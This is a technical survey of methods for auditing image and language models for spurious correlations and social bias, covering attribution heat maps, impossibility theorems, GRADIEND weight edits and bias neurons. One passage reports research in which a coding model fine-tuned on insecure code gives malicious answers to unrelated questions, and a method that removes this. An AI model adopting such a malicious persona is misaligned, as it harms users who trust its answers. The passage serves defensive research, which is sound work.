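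The researchers then confirmed that each model had picked up the signal. They took images that lacked the signal and that the model assigned to other classes, added the signal, and counted how many the model then assigned to the signal's class. If more than 85% switched, they classified the model as relying on the signal. If fewer than 10% switched for every signal and class, they classified it as normal.

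They tested four attribution methods: the plain gradient, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. For each tagged image, they compared each method's heat map with an ideal map that highlights only the tag, using a visual similarity score that is close to 0 for random images and 1 for identical images. A good method should score high when the model relies on the tag and low when it doesn't.

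| Method | Hands: relies on tag | Hands: ignores tag | Knees: relies on tag | Knees: ignores tag | Dogs: relies on tag | Dogs: ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

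All four methods highlighted the tag nearly as much when the model ignored it as when the model relied on it. With the dogs, the plain gradient matched the ideal map better in the model that ignored the tag. Guided backpropagation was best at finding the tag but also most prone to false alarms. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

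An auditor who doesn't know about the signal may only have images without it. To imitate this, Adebayo and colleagues compared heat maps from the model that relies on the signal and the normal model on ordinary images. They conclude that the methods would not alert the auditor, but they overstate how clearly their results support this. For three of the four methods, the similarity between the two models' maps was between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak on the researchers' scale, so the maps did differ. An auditor with only one model, though, has no normal copy to compare it with and wouldn't know which differences to worry about.

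The researchers also tested two other kinds of explanation. In one, concept activation, the auditor collects examples of a concept, such as images with the tag, and finds the direction in the model's internal representation that separates them from other images. The method they used, TCAV, measures how often a small move in that direction raises the score for a class. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied them as concepts, but not the blur. It gave fewer false alarms than the heat maps. When the researchers supplied only ordinary medical concepts, they found no statistically significant difference between the model that relied on the spurious signal and the normal one.

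Training-point ranking uses influence functions, which use parameter gradients to estimate how much each training image affected the model's loss on a test image. For all three planted signals, when the test image contained the signal, the top-ranked training images contained it more often if the model relied on it. However, the auditor needs the training data and must already have chosen a test image with the signal.

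The best evidence about unknown signals comes from a study in which 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely would not recommend for deployment) to 5 (definitely would). Among people who were not warned about spurious signals, a model that relied on one got a median rating of 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad, TCAV or training-point ranking. The explanations raised some doubt but did not lead people to reject the model. Among people who were warned, only those using TCAV rejected it, with a median of 2. The median was 3 with either of the other explanations and 4 without one.

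### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives a mathematical reason to distrust some attributions. With only one feature, completeness fixes the attribution at f(x) − f(b), whatever the function does near x. For example, take the baseline b = 0 and the input x = 2. The functions x/2 and 1 − ReLU(1 − x) both rise from 0 to 1 between these points, so both receive an attribution of 1, although only the first responds to small changes at x = 2. The function |x − 1| − 1 equals 0 at both points and receives an attribution of 0, although its slope at x = 2 is 1.

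The main theorem extends this to models with many features. An auditor wants to tell apart two possible behaviours near an input, such as "the output stays the same when this feature changes" and "the output changes by at least ε". Sensitivity is the probability of recognising a model that responds to the feature, and specificity is the probability of recognising one that doesn't, each taken for the least favourable model. If the auditor decides from the attribution alone, then

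specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Someone who ignores the model and tosses a coin has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5, and so does equally well.

The theorem holds under these conditions:

- The attribution method is complete and linear. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients qualify, as does SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.
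- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes that interests the auditor.
- The possible models include ones that behave in either of the two ways within that range and are piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this. Linear models don't, and most attribution methods describe those correctly.

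The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the input and adjusts them elsewhere until their attributions match. An attribution near zero therefore doesn't prove that a feature is harmless. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical-trial study that used SHAP values near zero to conclude that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival measure.

The plain gradient does pass this test if the changes are small enough, because a slope describes the effect of small changes. It failed in the water example because removing all the water is a large change. Integrated gradients gave the right answer there because the auditor was interested in the baseline itself. With several features, integrated gradients can give the wrong answer even for setting one feature to its baseline value. If f = x₁ × x₂, the input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0), each feature receives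 an attribution of 1/2, but setting either one to 0 lowers the output by 1.

A theorem about the worst-case model doesn't show how often attributions fail in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues studied this first for the simple functions axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution. For a suitable baseline, the sign of any complete and linear attribution at x = 1 disagrees with the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained small networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, and varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods, including the plain gradient, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images. The image tests treated single pixels as features, but a watermark or a stretch of water covers many pixels,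 so these tests don't directly measure how well a heat map finds a background.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking a precise question and running the model repeatedly to answer it. If the output never changes more than L times as fast as a feature, n random trials within a range δ detect a change of ε with probability at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five trials are enough for 92%. Ten features that vary together need about 20,000 trials. These trials are a simple case of testing a model by editing its inputs.

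### Using the model's mistakes to find suspicious concepts

The people in the user study struggled because they didn't know what to look for. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) uses the mistakes of a frozen image classifier to produce a list of candidate spurious features. The auditor needs access to the model's internals and a set of images with correct class labels, but doesn't need labels for backgrounds or other suspected features.

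The method first builds a list of concepts for each class. It takes the images that the model assigns to the class, cuts them into patches and records the model's activations, its internal representation of each patch, at the last ReLU layer. It then approximates the table of activations A as a product of two smaller tables with no negative entries,

A ≈ U Wᵀ,

where each column of W is a concept and U records how strongly each patch expresses it. For Waterbirds, the researchers used ten concepts per class and patches about 50 pixels wide.

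Next, the method takes each misclassified image and shifts its activations a in the direction that reduces the loss:

a′ = a − d∇L(a).

The step size d is 20,000, and the method sets any negative results to zero. The model's weights stay the same. The auditor can express a and a′ in terms of the concepts to see which ones the step switched on or off.

A waterbird that the model mistook for a landbird still looks like a waterbird, so what it lacks is probably the water, and the step should add it. A landbird that the model mistook for a waterbird probably has water behind it, and the step should remove it. The reasoning is less secure for a waterbird half hidden by reeds, where the missing evidence may be the bird itself. The bias score of a concept is

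S = ½(E_FN + E_FP).

E_FN is calculated on images that the model wrongly left out of the class. It is the share of these images where the step adds the concept, minus the share where it removes it. E_FP is calculated on images that the model wrongly assigned to the class. It is the share where the step removes the concept, minus the share where it adds it. If E_FN is 70% and E_FP is 60%, the score is 0.65. Vitry and colleagues flag concepts that score above 0.55.

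Such a large step would be risky in the middle of a network, where slopes change from place to place. But in a ResNet only averaging and a linear layer come after the last ReLU, so the logits change at a constant rate. With two classes, the gradient of the standard loss there is

p × (w_wrong − w_true),

where p is the probability of the wrong class and the two w terms are the last layer's weights for each class. All landbirds mistaken for waterbirds therefore have gradients in the same direction. Since p is above 1/2 for a mistake, the gradient can't shrink towards zero as it does for a confident correct answer. In this setting, the method in effect compares the last layer's weights with the concepts present in the model's mistakes.

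On Waterbirds, with a pretrained and fine-tuned ResNet-18, the method flagged about four concepts, mostly vegetation for landbirds and open water for waterbirds. To check that the model used these concepts, the researchers subtracted them from the activations and remeasured worst-group accuracy. They repeated this with the same number of randomly chosen concepts.

| Model and audit images | Before | Without flagged concepts | Without random concepts |
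|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 45.9% | 63.8% | 43.7% |
| CelebA | 43.4% | 53.8% | 45.4% |
| Coloured digits, audit images with the same colour bias | 31.2% | 23.0% | 11.1% |
| Coloured digits, audit images without colour bias | 31.2% | 15.0% | 4.6% |
| Digits trained without colour bias, biased audit images | 88.3% | 82.4% | 79.3% |

The Waterbirds result is good evidence that the model relied on the flagged concepts, although the researchers chose the patch size and threshold using data where they knew the answer. They reused these settings for CelebA, where the flagged concepts were hair length, lips, eyes and background colour. These concepts were only weakly correlated with gender, the known spurious feature. The improvement on CelebA is also less certain, since the results of random removals varied widely from run to run.

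The method had more problems on the coloured digits. Removing the concepts it flagged reduced worst-group accuracy, possibly because those concepts mixed colour with shape. It also flagged between one and two concepts on average in models that had learned no colour bias. For the digit 9, which the researchers had paired with grey, it found no biased concept in any of ten runs. The method also only works if the model makes enough mistakes on the audit images. A biased model may make too few if those images share the bias.

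### Removing one patch at a time

*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2026) looks for spurious correlations in individual images without using gradients. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. ViT-B/16, the model tested in the paper, divides an image into 196 tokens. The method removes one token at a time, runs the model again and records how far the probability of the correct class falls. This fall is the token's influence. Mapping the influence of every token takes 197 runs, one with the whole image and one with each token removed.

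To judge the map, the auditor needs a hand-drawn box around the object. Kang and colleagues compute one index by dividing the average influence outside the box by the average inside, and a second by dividing the largest influence outside by the largest inside. They take a value above 1 as a sign of a spurious correlation. The second index is better at catching a small but powerful signal such as a watermark.

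Removing a token also avoids missingness bias, in which a model responds to the black or grey square used to cover part of an image. In one example, partly masking a picture of a corgi led ResNet-50 to classify it as a doormat. A transformer can process the remaining tokens without anything in place of the removed ones.

A test on nearly 39,000 ImageNet photographs, excluding those where the box covers almost the whole image, compared three models with the same architecture but different training. One was trained on labels, while the other two, DINO and MAE, were first trained on unlabelled images. In photographs that all three classified correctly, the index based on the largest influence averaged 0.64 for the label-trained model, 0.35 for DINO and 0.68 for MAE. In photographs that at least one model misclassified, it averaged 0.94, 0.83 and 0.84 respectively. Training therefore affects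 how much a model depends on what lies outside the box.

High values are harder to interpret. The classes with the highest averages included space bars, ping-pong balls and ice hockey pucks, which are very small. If influence were scattered at random, the largest value would fall outside a one-token box 195 times out of 196, so a high index is weak evidence when the object is tiny. Some boxes also mark the wrong region or leave out part of the object. Kang and colleagues advise reading the index as a measure of how much the model relies on what lies outside the box. That reliance may or may not be spurious.

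The method has trouble with widespread backgrounds for the same reason that the gradient was 0 at x = 2. If a photograph contains a hundred patches of water, the score may barely move when one of them disappears, because the other ninety-nine remain. A watermark that fits in one or two tokens is much easier to detect.

The researchers couldn't test the method's accuracy directly because ImageNet doesn't record which correlations a model has learned. As a partial check, they added noise to the object or to its surroundings in 4,375 photographs and noted which had the greater effect. The results agreed with the method's on 59.5% to 79.5% of the photographs, depending on the model and index. The researchers also applied the method to mammograms and found cases in which fine-tuned models depended on areas outside the breast, such as chest fat, but they don't report how common these cases were.

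### Choices that change the result

The choice of baseline can determine whether integrated gradients reveal a feature. The formula multiplies by x_j − b_j, so any feature with the same value in the input and the baseline gets a score of zero. In the two-feature classifier with weights of 1.39 and 2.94, suppose both features are +1. A baseline of zeros gives attributions of 1.39 for the core feature and 2.94 for the background. If the baseline instead has the same background and the opposite core feature, the attributions are 2.77 and 0. Likewise, a black baseline can hide a black watermark. A baseline should therefore lack the suspected feature, but an auditor who doesn't suspect a particular feature can only try several baselines. Bilodeau and colleagues found that a baseline of the smallest feature values generally did better than one of zeros, but there was no way to know this in advance.

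The choice of layer determines what the gradients score. At the input they score pixels, and the auditor has to decide whether a group of high-scoring pixels shows "water". Deeper in the network they can score whole concepts, and near the output the gradients are more stable. But a concept built from small patches can miss an attribute such as gender, which is spread over the whole face. Scoring individual neurons can also fail, as it did for Darbinyan and colleagues with DINOv2.

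Adebayo and colleagues recommend choosing images that contain the suspected signal and explaining the model's score for the class that the signal accompanies. If the signal is a tag planted in young children's X-rays, the auditor should explain the score for the youngest age group, even when the patient is older. Kang and colleagues instead measure influence on the correct class. When a photograph is misclassified, this identifies what supported the correct class, which may differ from what led to the error. An auditor who doesn't suspect a particular signal can start with misclassified images, as Vitry and colleagues do, preferably from a collection where the usual correlations are weaker.

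Some checks can expose an unreliable attribution. If integrated gradients don't add up to f(x) − f(b), the program used too few points along the line. If the highlighted region changes when the auditor switches between two reasonable baselines, the map depends as much on the baseline as on the model. A map that looks the same for a network with random weights can't reflect what the model learned, and some attribution methods produce plausible maps for such networks. If the auditor also has a second model known to ignore the feature, that model's map should not highlight it.

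Attribution methods can also disagree with each other. Kang and colleagues recalculated their index with Grad-CAM, which produces heat maps from gradients at a late layer. The correlation with the original index ranged from about zero to 0.33, so an auditor could reach different conclusions about the same photograph depending on the method. When Kang and colleagues removed the 20 tokens that each method ranked highest, the label-trained model's confidence fell by 0.20 with their method and by 0.11 with Grad-CAM. This comparison favours their method, which ranks tokens by the effect of removing them, but it also shows that a bright area on a heat map may not be the part of the image that matters most to the prediction.

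## Finding the weights that carry a suspected correlation with parameter gradients

An auditor who already suspects a correlation can use parameter gradients to look for the weights that carry it, whereas input gradients point to parts of a photograph or a sentence. The usual approach is to compute the gradient for each of two competing answers and subtract one gradient from the other.

### Subtracting one gradient from another

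The auditor gives the frozen model the sentence "Alice explained the vision as best ___ could," computes the loss as if "she" were the right answer, and backpropagates to get the gradient for every weight. The auditor then does the same for "he". Both gradients involve weights that have nothing to do with gender, such as those that make the model predict a pronoun rather than a verb. Subtracting one gradient from the other cancels whatever they share.

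Suppose the model has only two weights, and the gradient is (0.4, −0.1) for "she" and (−0.2, −0.1) for "he". The difference is

(0.4, −0.1) − (−0.2, −0.1) = (0.6, 0),

so only the first weight carries the distinction between the two words.

The cancellation has an exact meaning. The standard loss for a word is minus its logit plus a term that depends on the logits of all words. That second term is the same for "she" and "he", which leaves

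∇L(she) − ∇L(he) = −∇(z_she − z_he),

where L is the loss and z is a logit. The difference therefore measures how the gap between the two logits responds to each weight. In the example, raising the first weight by 0.01 lowers the gap by 0.006, and a small change to the second weight has no effect on it.

A weight that affects the choice between "she" and "he" doesn't necessarily link "she" to "Alice". To check, the auditor also needs a sentence about Bob, where "he" is the expected word. The auditor again subtracts the gradient for the alternative from the gradient for the expected word. If the result is (−0.6, 0), changing the first weight shifts the model towards the same pronoun for both names. If the result is (0.6, 0), raising that weight makes the expected pronoun less likely for both names, so the weight carries the link between name and pronoun.

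All this requires access to the weights, a suspicion the auditor can name, a pair of target words that expresses it, and sentences that contain no other clues to the answer.

### How GRADIEND works

One sentence gives a noisy result, because the difference also reflects the other words in it. Drechsel and Herbold (2025), in *GRADIEND*, train a small auxiliary network to find what the differences have in common across many sentences. Its input is the gradient g for the expected word. An encoder compresses g into a single number,

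h = tanh(W_e·g + b_e),

where tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. A decoder expands this number into a full set of changes to the weights,

dec(h) = h·W_d + b_d.

Training adjusts both parts until dec(h) is close to the gradient difference. The encoder learns to separate the sentences by gender without gender labels, because the sign of the difference depends on gender. If the audited model has n weights, then W_e, W_d and b_d each hold n numbers and b_e holds one, for a total of 3n + 1 trainable values.

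For the model with two weights, W_e, b_e, W_d and b_d contain seven values in total. Let W_e = (10, 0), b_e = −1, W_d = (0.6, 0) and b_d = (0, 0). The gradient (0.4, −0.1) for "she" after "Alice" gives h = tanh(3) = 0.995, and the decoder returns (0.597, 0), very close to the true difference. If the gradient for "he" after "Bob" is (−0.2, −0.1), then h = −0.995 and the decoder returns (−0.597, 0).

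The auditor can use the decoder to edit the model by replacing its weights W with

W + α·dec(h),

where α sets the size of the edit. With h = 1 and α = 0.1, the first weight rises by 0.06 and the second stays the same. This raises the loss for "she" and lowers it for "he", so the model shifts towards "he". Reversing the sign of either α or h shifts it towards "she".

The two parts of the decoder do different jobs. Suppose h is exactly +1 for women's names and −1 for men's, the names are equally common, and training minimises the squared error. If D_w and D_m are the average gradient differences for the two groups, the decoder arrives at

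W_d = (D_w − D_m)/2 and b_d = (D_w + D_m)/2.

In the first of the two cases for Bob, W_d is (0.6, 0) and b_d is zero. In the second, W_d is zero and b_d is (0.6, 0). So W_d describes a general preference for one pronoun, while b_d describes how strongly the pronoun depends on the name. This fits Drechsel and Herbold's finding that in BERT-base, b_d alone, which is what remains when h is set to 0, was a good direction for reducing bias.

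### How well the encoder separates the groups

Drechsel and Herbold tested seven models, all small by present standards: BERT-base, BERT-large, RoBERTa, DistilBERT, GPT-2, and the base and instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA-3.2-3B. For gender, they inserted names into sentences from books and removed sentences that revealed the gender in another way. For race and religion, they hid words such as "African" or "Jewish" in Wikipedia sentences. They left out the layers that turn the final representation into word predictions, so that any edit would affect the rest of the model.

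They then measured the correlation between h and the correct group, coded as +1 or −1, on new sentences with the same target words:

| Pair | Five smaller models | LLaMA-3.2-3B | LLaMA-3.2-3B, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female / male | 0.908 to 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.990 |
| Asian / Black | 0.962 to 0.997 | 0.901 | 0.897 |
| Asian / White | 0.956 to 0.985 | 0.884 | 0.877 |
| Black / White | 0.965 to 0.986 | 0.884 | 0.848 |
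| Christian / Jewish | 0.972 to 0.995 | 0.890 | 0.903 |
| Christian / Muslim | 0.984 to 0.996 | 0.786 | 0.714 |
| Jewish / Muslim | 0.978 to 0.996 | 0.821 | 0.863 |

The LLaMA models did worse on race and religion. Drechsel and Herbold think this is because their method does not yet handle multi-token targets properly, and LLaMA splits many racial and religious terms into several tokens, whereas "he" and "she" are single tokens.

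These correlations can be high even if the model doesn't rely on a stereotype. The auditor supplies the target word when computing the loss, so the gradient already contains information about that word. Even a model that ignored the name "Alice" would have different gradients for "she" and "he", and an encoder could learn to tell them apart. A high correlation therefore shows only that the encoder has found an axis between two words in the model's weights.

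Unrelated words are a somewhat harder test, because none were targets during the encoder's training and it should output a value near 0 for them. Including them lowered the average correlation for gender from 0.978 to 0.875, and individual models ranged from 0.660 for BERT-large to 0.984 for GPT-2.

Another option is to hold back some of the target words for testing. In *The GRADIEND Python Package*, Drechsel and Herbold (2026) trained an encoder on BERT to separate positive words such as "great" from negative ones such as "bad". The encoder also separated words it had not seen, though less clearly. This suggests that it had learned something about sentiment as well as the individual words, but the set of new words was small.

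The same paper compares many features within a multilingual version of BERT. Encoders trained on race gave "Muslim" values closer to those of "Asian" and "Black" than to those of "White", and "Muslim" was the only one of the three religions with a clearly negative sentiment value. The researchers treat the idea that the model learned a stereotype as a hypothesis, because they had no control features to show how often such a pattern would appear by chance.

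### Editing the weights as a test

If the method has found weights that carry a bias, changing them should change the bias and little else. For each trained GRADIEND, Drechsel and Herbold tried 15 values of h with 16 values of α. They chose the edit that best combined good general language prediction with high and nearly equal probabilities for the two groups' words.

They then ranked the edited models against other debiasing methods on two tests. StereoSet measures whether a model prefers stereotyped sentences to anti-stereotyped ones, and SEAT measures associations between sentence representations. The gender results below are averages over all seven models. They also include a language score, which is the percentage of cases in which a model prefers a meaningful sentence to a meaningless one, and GLUE, a collection of language tasks.

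| Version | Bias rank (higher is better) | Language score | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.17 | 87.46 | 68.70 |
| GRADIEND edit to balance the genders | 0.46 | 86.72 | 68.70 |
| INLP alone | 0.67 | 87.56 | 68.83 |
| Balancing edit with INLP | 0.88 | 87.06 | 68.23 |
| GRADIEND edit to favour women | 0.36 | 86.71 | 68.61 |
| GRADIEND edit to favour men | 0.32 | 87.13 | 69.64 |

INLP is an older method that removes gender information from a model's internal representations without changing its weights. It did better than the GRADIEND edit, but combining the two did best, and neither method reduced the model's language ability much.

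The researchers designed the edits in the last two rows to make the models more biased, yet both ranked above the unedited models. An improvement in rank therefore doesn't prove that an edit removed the intended bias. The pronoun probabilities are more direct evidence, and in BERT-base they moved towards "he" or "she" as expected from the signs of h and α.

Debiasing was harder for race and religion. The best edit for race, trained on "Asian" and "White", raised the bias rank from 0.44 to 0.58 but lowered the language score to 82.00. The edit for "Asian" and "Black" left the rank unchanged and lowered the language score to 79.32. For religion, the three edits raised the rank from 0.33 to between 0.42 and 0.44 and lowered the language score by 0.4 to 2.7 points. Drechsel and Herbold suggest noisy data was partly the cause, since "Christian" can be a first name and "black" a colour. Each edit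 also addresses only one pair of groups.

### Rules and associations in German grammar

A follow-up, *Understanding or Memorizing?* (Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold, 2026), uses such edits to test whether a model follows a rule or relies on associations between words. German has six forms of the singular definite article for twelve combinations of gender and case. "Der", for example, is the masculine nominative and also the feminine dative and genitive. The researchers trained GRADIEND to replace one article with another in particular combinations, then checked what changed in the other combinations. Their six models had at most about 3 billion weights each.

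The researchers first had to change the method because the models often gave the correct article such a high probability that its gradient was close to zero, which made training unstable. They used the gradient for the wrong article as the encoder's input instead. They also added examples from the other combinations with a target difference of zero, to discourage unwanted changes.

The edits still affected grammatical contexts they did not target. In GermanBERT, an edit to replace "der" with "die" in the feminine genitive raised the probability of "die" by 1.85 percentage points there, 1.40 points in the feminine dative and 0.66 points in the masculine nominative, compared with 0.18 points in sentences without articles. Most effects were smaller, because the researchers only accepted edits that kept at least 99% of the model's general language score.

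They also compared the 1,000 weights that each edit changed most. Among edits that swapped the same two articles, the highest overlap between any two edits averaged 75% to 90% across the models, depending on the articles. In a control group of edits with no articles in common, the highest overlap averaged 38.9%. Two random sets of 1,000 weights would overlap by only about 0.001% even in the smallest model, so the control result shows that some weights matter to almost any edit of this kind. A 30% overlap between the weights for two suspected biases would therefore not be enough to conclude that the biases are related.

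Drechsel and colleagues conclude that the models rely at least partly on memorised associations. Their results are consistent with this, but spillover could also occur if a model chose the article by grammatical rule and then used the same later weights whenever it produced "der". Editing those weights would affect every use of "der".

### Neurons behind a gap in probability

A related method identifies individual neurons instead of weights. In *The Devil is in the Neurons*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave language models sentences such as "The gender of this lonely person is ___" and compared the probabilities of "female" and "male". They applied integrated gradients to the size of the gap between the two, with a neuron's activation as the input and zero as the baseline. This finds neurons that contribute to the gap on particular inputs.

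Because the calculation changes only one neuron at a time, a neuron's score equals the gap with it active minus the gap with it switched off. The auditor could measure this directly by switching off the neuron. In their main check, the researchers switched off the highest-scoring neurons. The gap for gender with negative adjectives shrank by 23%, while switching off the same number of other neurons made little difference. Some reduction was to be expected, because they had selected neurons whose individual removal shrinks the gap. Doubling the activations is a more independent test, and it widened the gap by 29%.

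The effect carried over to StereoSet, where a stereotype score of 50 means no preference. Switching off the neurons moved BERT's score from 56.93 to 52.78 and RoBERTa's from 62.46 to 57.43, while their language scores fell by less than one point. When the researchers instead found the neurons for each word separately and switched off both sets, RoBERTa's language score fell from 91.70 to 30.61. Many of those neurons were evidently needed for other purposes. Taking the gap between the two words first avoids selecting them, for the same reason that subtracting the gradients for "she" and "he" removes what the two gradients share.

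Most of the neurons were in the last three of the twelve layers. FairBERTa, a version of RoBERTa trained on text with altered demographic terms to reduce bias, had about as many, but nearly a third had shifted from the last three layers to the first three. Liu and colleagues speculate that this shift explains why FairBERTa is less biased. The similar count also suggests that a model can behave in a less biased way without having fewer high-scoring neurons.

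Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026), in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, applied the method to newer models in English, Chinese, German and Filipino. They tested the models on ambiguous questions about two people, where the right answer is that nobody can tell. The bias score is

(1 − accuracy) × (2 × share of stereotyped answers − 1),

where the share counts only the answers that name one of the two people. They measured general ability with multiple-choice questions in the same four languages.

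| Model | Bias score before | Bias score after | General accuracy before | General accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.47 | 0.07 | 53.5% | 43.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B, instruction-tuned | 0.60 | 0.47 | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.39 | 0.29 | 41.0% | 39.5% |

Llama showed the largest fall in bias but also the largest loss of ability. Its result may partly reflect worse answers in general, because a model that named one of the two people at random would choose the stereotyped answer half the time and get a bias score of 0. The results for Olmo are more convincing, since its bias fell by about a quarter and its accuracy by only 1.5 points.

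Gamboa and colleagues also compared the top 500 neurons for each language. English and Chinese shared the most in all three models, up to 30.6%, while pairs that included Filipino shared few. They suggest that models encode bias differently in languages with little training data. But the Filipino sentences they used to find the neurons covered only gender and sexuality, so the low overlap may partly come from the difference in topics.

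Larger components can be riskier to remove. *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads* (2026) examines attention heads, the parts of a transformer that pass information between tokens. In DistilGPT-2, choosing which heads to edit by their plain gradient reduced the gap on WinoBias, a test of stereotypes about occupations, from 14.65 to 4.49, but raised the language-modelling loss from 126 to 312. The paper's own method, ROBIN, reduced the gap less, to 6.95, but raised the loss only to 135. An auditor who looked only at the bias test would have chosen the plain gradient method, despite its much greater damage to language modelling.

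### Whether spurious features produce large gradients

Some methods use gradients to prevent a spurious correlation during training. In their work on coloured digits and images of dogs and cats, Kim and colleagues trained a second network to predict the colour from the first network's internal features. They reversed the sign of the second network's gradient before passing it back to the first, so that training made the colour harder to predict. For a network trained on bright dogs and dark cats, this raised accuracy on dark dogs and bright cats from 75.0% to 90.3%. The method can't probe a finished model because it works during training and requires knowing the bias in advance.

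Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, try to find a spurious feature without naming it first. One of their examples is a model that learns to write insecure code and then gives malicious answers to unrelated questions. They argue that the training examples contain both a task (writing code with security flaws) and a persona (someone hiding malicious intent), and that the model learns both. They write each example's gradient as the sum of a spurious part and a task part.

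If the spurious part points in the same direction in every example and the task part is spread over many directions, the spurious part should dominate the total change in the weights. The researchers fine-tune the model once with LoRA, which adds a small update to each weight matrix, and extract the strongest pattern in each update. A pattern here is an input direction paired with an output direction. Their theorem gives a lower bound on how well it matches the spurious feature:

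match ≥ 1 − 2m/(a√r) − noise,

where a perfect match is 1, a is the average size of the spurious part, m is the size of the average task gradient, and r is the number of directions over which the task is spread. The noise shrinks as the number of examples grows. If a is twice m and r is 25, the match is at least 0.8 before noise. If a is only a fifth of m, the bound is −1 and guarantees nothing.

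The theorem therefore assumes that a is much larger than m, which Gilligan-Lee and colleagues summarise as "Spurious means surprising". A pretrained model has already learned something about coding, so the task should produce moderate gradients. It does not predict malicious intent in every example, so the persona should produce large gradients.

The two-feature classifier, whose fully trained weights are 1.39 (core) and 2.94 (spurious), provides a simple test. The table gives the average gradient with its sign reversed for four starting points, so a positive value means the first training step raises the weight.

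| What the model has already learned | Starting weights (core, spurious) | Push on the core weight | Push on the spurious weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 0) | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Core feature only | (1.39, 0) | 0 | 0.29 |
| Spurious feature only | (0, 2.94) | 0.06 | 0 |
| Both | (1.39, 2.94) | 0 | 0 |

The assumption holds in the second row, where the model already uses the genuine feature and the spurious one is new. In the third row, the model already relies on the spurious feature, and the whole gradient falls on the genuine one. In the first row, the spurious feature gets the larger gradient only because it predicts the label better, and a genuine feature that predicted the label equally well would get the same gradient. Gradient size therefore shows which features are new to the model and useful for fitting the training data, whether or not they are spurious.

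Gradients on individual examples can also mislead. In the fully trained classifier, an example's gradient for either weight has a size of 0.01 or 0.17 if the background agrees with the label and 0.83 or 0.99 if it doesn't, so the largest gradients come from exceptions to the spurious correlation. The German articles show the same effect in a real model, where gradients were near zero for predictions the model was already confident about. A stereotype learned in pretraining could therefore go unnoticed.

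The researchers' experiments resemble the second row. After finding the strongest pattern, they restarted fine-tuning and removed that pattern from every gradient. In a 32-billion-weight coding model, this reduced misaligned answers from 59.1% to 0%, or from 4.0% to 0% if incoherent answers are excluded. The model still wrote insecure code in 92.3% of tests, compared with 93.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. In a 1.5-billion-weight model trained on bad medical advice, misaligned answers fell from 2.7% to 0.5% with no loss on the task.

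A third experiment used financial advice from Reddit, selected so that 70% of the posts leaned politically right. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of a right-leaning answer on unrelated topics from 0.336 to 0.473. With the method, it rose only to 0.397. The three experiments are good evidence that the strongest pattern carried much of the unwanted behaviour in these cases, though the researchers had chosen datasets where they expected their assumptions to hold.

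They also cite an earlier experiment in which the same insecure code did not cause misalignment when it was presented as teaching material. This supports their view that the persona matters, but the experiment measured the model's answers, not the size of the gradients.

When the assumption fails, the theorem's guarantee no longer holds, but the procedure still returns a strongest pattern, which could be part of the task. This conflicts with Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' argument that their method correctly doesn't identify a spurious feature in that case. An auditor can't check the assumption directly because they can't see the two parts of the gradient separately. With copies of a model from before and after fine-tuning, they can use the strongest pattern as a lead, but must still work out what it represents and whether it is spurious.

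## Reading correlations directly from the learned weights

In the last layer of a classifier, each class has a list of weights, one for each number in an image's internal representation. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on photographs and their captions, can help an auditor translate these weights into words. It turns both images and text into lists of numbers of the same length, called embeddings, and gives the word "lake" an embedding similar to those of photographs of lakes. If a classifier uses CLIP's embeddings as its internal representation, an auditor can compare the weights for a class with the embedding of any phrase.

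### From the class name to the learned weights

Păduraru, Bărbălau and colleagues (2024), in *WASP*, introduced a method that makes this comparison. They renamed it BEE for the version in the proceedings of the ICLR conference, *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2026). It has five steps:

1. A captioning program describes the training images, and a keyword program extracts phrases from the captions. These phrases are the candidate concepts.
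2. The auditor sets up a linear classifier in which the weights for each class equal the embedding of the class name.
3. Training on the frozen embeddings of the images moves the weights away from the class names, towards whatever separates the classes in this dataset.
4. A small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, deletes words that belong to a class from the phrases. WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy, catches others, such as "pelican" when the classes are birds.
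5. The auditor scores the remaining concepts and keeps the highest for each class.

The score of concept c for class k is

s(k, c) = w_k·c − min_j (w_j·c),

where w_k is the list of trained weights for class k, c is the embedding of the concept, and the minimum is over all classes. Every list has length 1, so each product is a similarity between −1 and 1.

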